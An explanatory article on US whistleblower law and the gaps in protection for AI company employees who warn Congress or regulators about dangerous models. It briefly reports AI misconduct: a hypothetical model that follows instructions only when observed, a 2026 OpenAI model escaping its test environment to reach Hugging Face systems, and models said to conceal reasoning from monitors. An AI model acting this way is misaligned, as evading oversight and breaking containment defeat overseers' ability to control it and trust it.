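# US legal protection for telling Congress and regulators about wrongdoing or danger, and whether it covers AI employees

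## How US whistleblower law decides who is protected

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to someone with the power to act on it. Dozens of US federal and state laws, called whistleblower statutes, forbid employers from retaliating against people for doing this. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats and other harm at work. Each statute protects only certain workers who report certain matters to certain recipients, such as a member of Congress, a federal agency, a manager or a journalist. A report that meets a statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure. A worker whose report meets no statute's conditions has roughly the same job security as any other American employee, which for most people is very little.

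### Employment at will

Under at-will employment, an employer can dismiss a worker without notice or a reason, unless a contract or a law forbids it. Forty-nine states follow this doctrine, according to *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a law-journal note on health and safety whistleblowers; Montana has been the exception since 1987. A fired whistleblower therefore can't win a case just by showing that the firing was unfair. She needs a law that forbids firing her for that particular reason, which can come from a legislature or a court.

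In 1959 a California appeals court became the first to make an exception of this kind, in a case that Muhl (2001) recounts in *The employment-at-will doctrine*. Peter Petermann worked for the Teamsters union when a state legislative committee investigating corruption in the union subpoenaed him. The union told him to lie. He answered truthfully, and the union fired him the next day. The court let him sue, reasoning that perjury is a crime and that ruling against him would encourage it. Lawyers now call this claim wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, or the public-policy exception. Muhl counted 43 states that recognized it in October 2000. New York's highest court was among those that refused to recognize it, reasoning that legislators are better placed than judges to change such a basic rule.

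Commentators disagree about how much the exception would help someone who warns about AI. Stephen Kohn, an attorney who represents whistleblowers, said in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* (2024) that it should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, without the developer having to prove a violation of law. But Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025), a policy paper in favor of a federal AI statute, that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation.

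The cases mostly support the pessimists. One of the broadest readings of the exception that Muhl found, a 1981 Illinois decision, still concerned a man who had told the police about a suspected crime. Even reporting a crime may not be enough. Ali describes Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, who reported that coworkers were sabotaging the company's lines to earn overtime repairing them. He alleged that someone had died because the lines were down during a medical emergency. The company fired him within a year. West Virginia is one of the few states with a comparatively flexible version of the test, and a state statute made the sabotage a crime, but the state's highest court ruled against him in 2023. In the court's view, the statute dealt with damage to property and did not announce a substantial public policy.

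### One industry at a time

Congress has tended to pass whistleblower laws after a scandal, and to write each one for the industry where the scandal occurred. It passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because contractors were defrauding the Union Army. The collapse of the energy trader Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this pattern as always a step behind.

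Many other protections began as clauses in larger regulatory statutes. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, mainly sets rules for safe workplaces, but it also protects employees who report unsafe ones. Such a clause normally covers only reports about matters the statute regulates. Wilson and colleagues note that aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining all have their own protections. The technology industry has none, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the office that advises the House on whistleblowers. Tech workers' reports have to qualify under laws on other subjects, such as workplace safety or securities fraud. A bill written for AI workers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*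 (2026).

Kohn put the number of federal whistleblower laws at about 60 in 2024, but the count depends on what one includes. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2024) has 65 entries, but some are discrimination and labor laws that few people would call whistleblower laws, such as the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. It also leaves out laws that declare a right without providing a way to enforce it. A 2013 survey by the same office reviewed 40 laws, 11 of which Congress enacted after 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower Laws, and More from CRS*.

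### Why AI insiders matter, and one example

The case for protecting AI workers in particular is that they often know about risks that outsiders cannot see. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with too little public information about safety practices and testing before release. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that often only the people who helped to build a model can identify its risks. The government could also learn of those risks in other ways, for example through outside audits and compulsory safety tests, but Bullock and Arnold saw little prospect in 2025 that the United States would soon require them.

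Thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, had made a similar argument in a public letter on June 4, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six of them signed anonymously. The letter appeared weeks after news that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away their right to criticize it. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks but have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. They argued that employees could disclose these risks, but confidentiality agreements prevented them. They considered existing whistleblower law inadequate because it deals mainly with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

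Their requests went to the companies. They asked them to:

- give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns openly, with trade secrets protected;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

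According to TechTarget, OpenAI replied that it already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Such a promise from a company may be worth having, but statutes decide what happens in a case like the following.

A safety researcher at a privately held AI company has run tests that suggest a new model evades oversight by following its instructions only when it appears to be under observation. She wants to tell a senator or a federal agency, but she knows of no law that the company has broken.

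The example is plausible. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Bullock and Arnold reach a similar conclusion about a hypothetical case in which a company releases a model that its own evaluators think could carry out devastating cyberattacks.

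### The six questions

Suppose that the researcher's employer fires her for speaking. To win under a whistleblower statute, she needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the statute bind her employer?
2. Does it protect workers in her position?
3. Does it cover the subject of her report?
4. Does it cover the recipient she chose?
5. Was her belief reasonable?
6. Did the report cause the harm she suffered?

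The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under 25 of the federal statutes, breaks the test into slightly different parts. Its *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a connection between the activity and the action. Under either version, a claim usually fails if any one part is missing.

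The statutes differ widely in whom they protect, as four in the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's compilation show.

| Statute | Employers it binds | Subjects it covers | Recipients it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act | State and local education agencies | Possible violations of the act | Anyone |
| American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 | Non-federal employers that receive money under the act | Violations of law, gross waste, dangers to public health or safety, and some other abuses, all tied to that money | Members of Congress, regulators, law enforcement, inspectors general, courts, supervisors and some others |
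| Criminal antitrust provision, added in 2020 | Employers in general | Antitrust violations and related crimes | The federal government and supervisors |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act | Employers in general | Money laundering and violations of rules within the Treasury's jurisdiction | Members and committees of Congress, regulators, law enforcement and supervisors |

The laws in this table together contain nearly everything the safety researcher needs, but she cannot combine the recipient allowed by one with the subject covered by another. The money-laundering law would protect her if she spoke to any member of Congress, but only about financial crime. The 2009 economic stimulus act comes closer. It protects a report to a member of Congress about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," even if no one has broken a law, but the danger must relate to stimulus money.

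Protection also depends on the worker's employment status. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which has some of the broadest wording about dangers, protects only federal employees. The antitrust provision also covers contractors, subcontractors and agents, and the House fact sheet mentions laws that also cover job applicants, interns and volunteers. A researcher who tests models as an outside contractor could lose a claim that an employee would win.

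Many people who seem to deserve protection don't get it because whistleblower statutes don't cover the kind of problem they reported. A Georgia hospital fired Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse whose case Ali recounts, after she told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed because no law in the state made understaffing illegal, and she had no other claim to bring because Georgia does not recognize the public-policy exception. In Ohio, a dental assistant and a hygienist reported a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. They lost their statutory claim because the court found that what they described was not a criminal offense. But Ohio recognizes the exception, and their claim under it survived the employer's attempt to end the case before trial.

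A worker can also lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient first. Ali notes that many state statutes require a worker to tell a supervisor first, while others require her to go to the government first. She may have to guess which rule applies, perhaps without a lawyer.

The requirement of reasonable belief is more generous, because it protects a mistaken report if a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed it. But statutes differ on what the whistleblower must reasonably believe. California's general whistleblower law requires reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. It would not protect the safety researcher, even if she has excellent grounds for thinking the model dangerous, because she does not believe that anyone has broken a law.

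The last issue is causation, because employers often say they fired the worker for some other reason, such as poor performance. Under the 2009 stimulus law, the worker has to show only that her disclosure was a "contributing factor", which means it played some part in the decision. She can do so by pointing to suspicious timing. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Other statutes put a heavier burden on the worker.

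### Protection, immunity and reward

Protection from retaliation gives a worker rights against her employer concerning her job. If she proves retaliation, she may get her job back and receive lost pay. The protection generally does not stop her employer from suing her. The House fact sheet warns that private-sector whistleblowers can face retaliatory lawsuits, such as for defamation, and that employers may also refer them for criminal investigation on a pretext.

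Immunity is a defense against that sort of legal action. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity, on certain conditions, to a person who discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, or in a court filing under seal. Wilson and colleagues stress that it does not cover disclosures to competitors, the press or the public. It also does not protect anyone's job, so a company that could not sue the safety researcher over a trade secret might still be free to fire her.

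The government rewards some whistleblowers with money for useful information. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By mid-2025 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. Whistleblowers in such programs typically receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka, 2026). A warning about a danger that breaks no law earns no reward, because there is no penalty to share.

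Agencies differ in which of these they can offer. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared four of them. The SEC pays awards and investigates retaliation. OSHA pays no awards but can obtain relief for workers who have suffered retaliation. The Federal Trade Commission invites tips about fraud and anticompetitive conduct and can keep a tipster's identity confidential. It has no statutory authority to protect tipsters from their employers, although its officials told GAO that some retaliation might violate the laws they enforce.

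## Telling Congress: strong rights for federal employees, few for private ones

Federal employees have had a right to inform Congress since 1912. If the safety researcher who wants to tell a senator about her test results had run the same tests for a federal agency, she would have that right, and a second law would probably protect her job. She has neither protection because she works for a private company.

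### The right of 1912

In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt forbade federal employees to disclose information to Congress without a supervisor's permission. President Taft issued the same order in 1909, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Happy Birthday Lloyd-La Follette Act*, and members of Congress called it a gag rule. Congress responded with the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912. The act limited the grounds for firing civil servants and protected postal workers who joined unions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Gags and Grievance* recounts. Its provision on communicating with Congress, now section 7211 of Title 5 of the US Code, provides that employees' right to petition Congress, or to give information to either house, a committee or a member, "may not be interfered with or denied."

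The sentence does not limit the subject matter, so an employee need not suspect a crime or a danger. But it sets no penalty and names no court or agency to hear complaints, and courts have been reluctant to create remedies themselves. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), a NASA engineer who had publicly criticized his agency tried to sue the director who demoted him. The Supreme Court refused to allow a First Amendment claim for damages because Congress had already set up civil-service appeals for such disputes. The same reasoning makes it hard to sue directly under section 7211.

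Congress has tried to enforce the right through its annual appropriations laws, which forbid agencies to pay the salary of any official who prevents another federal employee from communicating with Congress. The best-known test came after the head of the Medicare agency, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire his chief actuary for giving lawmakers cost estimates of a 2003 drug bill. The GAO concluded that the government could not lawfully pay Scully's salary. The Justice Department disagreed, saying that agency officials may control what their staff tell Congress. The executive branch has long held this position, and courts have at times avoided settling the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). An employee fired for talking to a senator therefore usually has to rely on a different statute.

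### The Whistleblower Protection Act

That statute is normally the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. It protects most executive-branch employees, as well as applicants and former employees, who disclose what they reasonably believe to be any of the following:

- a violation of law;
- serious mismanagement or waste of public money;
- an official's misuse of power;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

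Under the last item, a federal employee may be able to report a dangerous AI system even if it breaks no law. Disagreement with a policy is not protected by itself. An official who thinks the government approves models too readily is protected for saying so only if she reasonably believes her information shows one of the problems on the list.

Under the main clause of the act, a federal employee can tell anyone, including a newspaper, about wrongdoing or danger unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defense or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court read the first exception narrowly in 2015, holding in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* that an agency's own regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. A separate clause covers disclosures to Congress and has no exception for statutes when the information is unclassified. This could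 matter a great deal to government AI testers, because companies give them confidential information and a federal criminal statute restricts what officials may do with a company's trade secrets. A tester who gave such material to a congressional committee would keep her protection, but she might lose it if she gave the same material to a reporter.

The act also protects disclosures about censorship of research or technical analysis, if the employee reasonably believes the censorship breaks the law or could cause one of the other listed harms. A government scientist whose superiors suppressed an alarming evaluation could use this provision.

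The act mainly covers misconduct in government. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect a tax agent who had reported a private company for wrongdoing that did not involve the government. A federal tester who tells a senator only that a company's model is dangerous might be unprotected for the same reason. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she also reported that her agency knew of the danger and ignored it.

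An employee who suffers retaliation can use an enforcement process that section 7211 doesn't provide. She first complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates. If the office closes the case, or 120 days pass, she can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order her agency to remedy the retaliation. After the Board, she can go to a federal court.

### Gag orders

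Since 2012 the law has also barred agencies from imposing or enforcing a nondisclosure agreement unless it includes a prescribed statement that the agreement does not override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report wrongdoing to an inspector general, or use any other whistleblower protection. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC, 2017) traces the rule to a condition that Senator Charles Grassley has attached to spending laws since the late 1980s.

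The rule became newly important in 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, proposed a nondisclosure agreement for all federal workers. Fifteen attorneys general objected that it defined non-public information too broadly and threatened to dismiss people who refused to sign, according to *Attorney General Jones Slams Trump Administration's Proposed Non-Disclosure Agreement for Federal Employees* (Virginia Attorney General's Office). After *MacLean*, such an agreement could not by itself remove a disclosure's protection, but it could still frighten people who have never heard of the case. An agency can also neglect the rule, as the National Security Agency apparently did. Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported a finding that the NSA's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law.

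Two House Democrats introduced a bill in November to deny OPM funding for its NDA plan (Wagner 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). An earlier bill would let whistleblowers sue if they are disciplined under such agreements (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

### Classified information and the intelligence agencies

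Federal employees have fewer choices of recipient when the information is classified. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them for disclosing it to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. They can take other classified matters to the Special Counsel or an inspector general.

The act does not cover employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several other intelligence agencies at all. They have a separate route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, for what the law calls an "urgent concern." This is, roughly, a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, and a difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. The route has several steps:

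1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not pass it on, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

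The agency's leadership therefore learns of the complaint before Congress does and can delay it. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible, and released it only after a public dispute. The 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 statute do, but they rely on reviews inside the executive branch. An analyst at the National Security Agency who found that an AI model could carry out devastating cyberattacks could use this route to reach the intelligence committees, but it would not protect her if she called her own senator instead.

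### What changed for government AI staff in 2025 and 2026

On paper, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers AI evaluators at a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but not those at the intelligence agencies. It also excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character," an exclusion that used to affect few career staff. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management finalized Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career employees who influence policy, and in June President Trump moved nearly 8,000 posts into it. They include chief information officers and several other roles involving AI, data and cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*.

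These employees now work at will. Their agencies can dismiss them in a single step without advance notice, according to Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). They fall outside the section of the code that contains the Whistleblower Protection Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, and they cannot take a retaliation claim to the Special Counsel.

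OPM says the ban on retaliation survives because OPM requires each agency to adopt and enforce its own. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replies in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that protection without independent enforcement is "merely symbolic." The critics have the stronger argument. An internal policy may restrain a conscientious agency, but an employee whose leaders want her gone must ask those same leaders for relief. Section 7211 has no exception for policy jobs, so she still has the right to inform Congress, but she has almost no way to enforce it.

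Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* that about 97% of the reclassified employees are in the top grade of the ordinary pay scale or in senior leadership. A junior tester has probably kept her protection, but the official who runs her program may have lost it, and a senator might take that official more seriously. OPM has estimated that the category could eventually cover about 50,000 posts. Unions and other groups are challenging it in court.

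The agencies that enforce the law for everyone else have also changed. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, Cathy Harris. For roughly half of that year the board had too few members to decide appeals. In July 2026 OPM, which unlike the board is not meant to be independent of the president, issued rules that move several kinds of appeal from the board to itself, according to Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. The Office of Special Counsel disputes that it has weakened. Writing on its behalf in *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026*, Baldis says the year's results were among the strongest in its history, despite a 43-day shutdown. That is the agency's own assessment, and there are still employees it can no longer help.

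### Private employees

No general federal law protects a private employee who gives information to Congress. Section 7211 and the Whistleblower Protection Act apply only to government workers. Some of the narrower statutes do name members or committees of Congress as recipients. They include the money-laundering law and the 2009 stimulus law described earlier, and the following:

| Statute | Workers it covers | What they may tell Congress about |
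|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and of some of their contractors | Securities fraud and certain other frauds |
| Federal contractor statutes | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Misconduct and dangers connected with federal contracts or grants |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railroad employees | Violations of railroad safety and security law, and misuse of public money for railroad safety |
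| National Transit Systems Security Act | Public transit employees | The same matters in public transit |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Employees in the nuclear industry | Existing or proposed nuclear safety law, if they testify |

The nuclear provision comes closest to the protection AI workers lack when they testify to Congress. It covers an engineer who testifies about a proposed change to nuclear safety law, so she can explain a danger that current law doesn't address. Some other statutes, including the antitrust provision, protect reports to "the Federal Government," so it is unclear whether they cover reports to a senator.

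California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees of most of the leading AI companies, protects people who testify before a "public body" that is holding a hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee arguably counts as a public body. But the law still would not protect the safety researcher, because she does not suspect a violation.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which plainly includes telling a senator about a danger. But it restrains only the government, so a state university might violate it by firing a researcher for writing to Congress, while a private employer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would not.

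The First Amendment gives even public employees only limited protection. Courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties, which would exclude a safety report that a government tester writes as part of the job.

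Lawyers have tried to extend the First Amendment to private workplaces indirectly, through the public-policy exception to at-will employment. In *Novosel v. Nationwide Insurance* (1983), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law let a man sue after his employer fired him for refusing to lobby the state legislature on its behalf. The court found the necessary public policy in the constitutional protection of political speech, but most courts since have declined to follow it. A Connecticut statute goes further and lets private employees sue over discipline for speech that the First Amendment would protect, provided the speech did not substantially interfere with their work, but few frontier AI researchers work in that state.

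### The crime of obstructing Congress

Under section 1505 of the federal criminal code, anyone who corruptly or by threats obstructs an inquiry by either house of Congress or a congressional committee can go to prison for up to five years. A manager who threatened to fire an employee for speaking to a committee's investigators might well commit this crime. A related law against witness tampering covers threats meant to prevent testimony to Congress.

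These laws do little for someone who has already lost her job. Section 1505 applies only to an inquiry by a chamber or a committee, and an engineer's letter to one senator probably does not amount to one. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and a conviction would not restore the employee's job. Obstruction is also harder to prove if the company dismissed her after she had told investigators everything she knew.

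Another section of the code, 1513, deals with retaliation directly. One provision makes it a crime to interfere with a person's livelihood because she gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. Another protects witnesses in official proceedings, including those before Congress, but only from bodily injury and damage to their property. Neither covers an engineer who loses her job for testifying to a committee about a dangerous model.

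### Volunteering and answering a subpoena

A congressional subpoena improves her position because it legally requires her to appear. She risks prosecution for contempt if she defies it, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse her from answering. If her employer fired her for complying, she could argue that it had punished her for obeying the law.

This argument resembles the one that succeeded in 1959 for Peter Petermann, whom a legislative committee had also subpoenaed. It would probably be strongest in California, where he brought his case. But Petermann's union had told him to commit perjury, and an AI company that only wanted its employee to stay silent would have done something less clearly criminal. In states that reject the public-policy exception, such as New York and Georgia, she might have no claim. No general federal statute forbids private employers from firing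 congressional witnesses, whether or not they were subpoenaed.

Most people who talk to Congress do so without a subpoena. Committees rely mainly on voluntary cooperation and use letters, interviews and requests for information before they compel anyone, according to Mondaq's *Year In Preview* (2025). An employee who answers an informal request from committee staff is legally a volunteer, so witnesses who are willing to talk sometimes ask for a "friendly" subpoena first. An individual senator usually cannot issue one, because the power belongs to committees, which the majority controls.

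People who have already left a company have less to fear from speaking to Congress. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced systems safe, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He had resigned seven months earlier, so OpenAI could not fire him, but it might still have had other leverage over him, such as confidentiality obligations.

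### Shane Jones

Shane Jones spoke up while he was still employed as an engineer at Microsoft. In December 2023 he found a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He did, then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he complied.

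In January 2024 he wrote to Washington State's two senators and others. In March he wrote to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product built on the same model. He warned that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualized images and asked the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features, according to AIWI. The group also reports that one of the six named insiders it studied still works for the company where they raised concerns. This must be Jones, since the others had all left their companies.

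If Microsoft had fired Jones, he would have had a difficult case. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to Microsoft as a public company and protects reports to members of Congress, but Jones was complaining about harmful images and would have had to connect them to some kind of fraud. The Federal Trade Commission had no power to protect him. His letters to senators were not part of any committee's inquiry, so the obstruction statute would probably not have applied. His best hope might have been Washington State's version of the public-policy exception, which can cover whistleblowing but requires a clear public policy on the subject. His experience shows that an AI employee can write to Congress and keep his job, but it is weak evidence that the law protected him, since publicity and Microsoft's own restraint would explain the outcome equally well.

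### The calls for testimony in November 2026

In late 2026 members of Congress began asking for what Jones had volunteered. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, and that some of these models had concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

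Casar had reason to doubt that questioning the companies would be enough. In August, he and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), but as members of the minority they could not compel anyone to testify. In October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again. They pointed out that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings. They also asked the company to promise not to fire staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*), because no general law required this.

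On January 3, 2027, Democrats will take control of the congressional committees that issue subpoenas. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* lists AI safety among the Democrats' likely priorities and predicts that investigators may turn to companies and private citizens if the Trump administration resists their demands.

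It is less clear that they will call ordinary employees. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' statements, and many of the investigations they had promised by December 1 concerned Nvidia and its chip sales to China. Casar also wants chief executives to testify under oath, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. Democrats have not decided whether a special AI committee or the existing committees will take the lead, so an engineer who wants a subpoena may not yet know whom to ask.

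Until January, an AI employee who responds to Casar's call will almost certainly do so as a volunteer. After that, a committee could subpoena her, which would strengthen a claim under state law but would not give her a general federal one. In preparation for these inquiries, Trump ordered federal contractors on November 20 to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work or communications with the executive branch. The order does not mention employees and leaves the contractor whistleblower statutes in force, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026).

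## Employees of companies that hold federal contracts

The contractor statutes that Trump's November order left in force give some private employees rights close to those of federal workers. They may protect someone who reports a serious danger even if no law was broken. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an AI employee in that position would have any legal recourse, but they did not discuss these statutes. The statutes may be the best federal protection available to workers at AI companies that sell to the government.

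Two laws protect contractors' employees who report wrongdoing or danger. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title covers work for most civilian agencies, and section 4701 of its *Armed Forces* title covers work for the Defense Department and NASA. Congress passed the defense law in 1986. It added the civilian one in 2013 as a four-year trial and made it permanent in 2016.

### Who can speak, and to whom

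Both statutes protect employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, so they cover staff at universities and nonprofits with federal research grants as well as at companies. They also protect employees of personal services contractors, who work for an agency much as its own staff do. A researcher at a state university may have trouble enforcing these rights, because courts have limited suits against states that have not given up their immunity, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*. A self-employed consultant who tests models for an AI company may have no protection because she is not an employee.

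The employee must make her disclosure to one of these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract or grant (under section 4701, a Defense Department or NASA employee who oversees contracts);
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
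- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The safety researcher could therefore write to her senator. Her legal protection would be weaker if she wrote to a government AI expert with no role in the contract, and the statutes do not protect her if she goes to a journalist. Inside the company, a compliance officer clearly qualifies as a recipient for her report, but a colleague on another research team probably doesn't.

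### Intelligence work

Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies. Employees of their contractors lose protection for a disclosure if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or they discovered the information while providing services to one.

This exclusion depends on the disclosure, so an AI company's employees do not lose all coverage when it sells a model to the National Security Agency. If an engineer found a dangerous flaw while installing the model there and reported it to a senator, the statutes would not protect her. A colleague who found the same flaw in the company's own laboratory would have a much better claim, as long as she said nothing about what the agency does with the model. According to the House fact sheet, separate laws cover intelligence contracts. Section 4712 also does not create a new right to disclose classified information.

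### Must the danger concern the contract?

An employee needs a reasonable belief that her information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of federal contracts or grants;
- gross waste of federal money;
- abuse of authority in connection with such contracts or grants;
- any breach of law or regulation that is related to them;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

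Only the wording about danger mentions neither contracts nor public money. Section 4701 puts it in a separate paragraph from the wording on contracts and funds. Congress could have written a narrower rule, as it had in the 2009 stimulus law. Read literally, the contractor statutes would protect an employee who reports that her company's consumer chatbot helps people make biological weapons, even if the company's only federal contract is for office software.

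An employer would reply that these laws exist to protect public spending, and that Congress can't have meant one small contract to bring every safety dispute in a large company under federal law. Some descriptions of the statutes imply that the reported problem must be connected to a federal contract or grant. The University of Alabama's *Notice of Federal Whistleblower Protections* says the law covers reports of "misconduct related to a Federal contract or grant," although it then lists danger without that condition. Representative Eric Burlison, who managed the House debate on a bill to amend both statutes, also spoke of danger "related to a contract or grant," according to the Congressional Record (2026).

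The courts do not appear to have settled the question. The closest important case is *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services, LLC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2023. Sana Kappouta was a linguist for a defense contractor in Baghdad. A drunk coworker shoved her at the embassy bar, officials pressed her to report it, and her employer tried to transfer her and then fired her. The Defense Department's inspector general found that her complaint had merit and recommended that she get her job back. The court disagreed. It held that a violation of law is related to a defense contract only if it concerns the contract's purpose or affects the contractor's services, and that the after-work shove did neither.

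The ruling matters for AI because the court's decisions bind federal trial courts in California. But the court was interpreting the words "related to a Department contract," which do not appear in the paragraph on danger. The judges listed danger among the protected subjects without saying whether it needed a similar connection to a contract. They wrote that Congress "reminds us of the limits of the statutory scope at each step," which an employer would quote, but every example they gave came from the paragraph on contracts and funds.

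A federal trial court in Virginia had also read the statutes narrowly in *Ficarra v SourceAmerica* (2020). Ficarra told his employer, a nonprofit, that it was underreporting profits on commercial contracts unrelated to the government. According to PubKGroup, his complaint alleged that ethics officials had agreed with him, but the court dismissed his case because neither statute covered the disclosure. His report was about money, so this case also leaves open how the statutes apply to reports of danger.

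The employee has the better argument from the statute's text, but the first AI worker to rely on it will be taking a risk. She would be safer if she could truthfully connect the danger to the government's use of the model, for example by showing that the version her company supplies to an agency has the same flaw.

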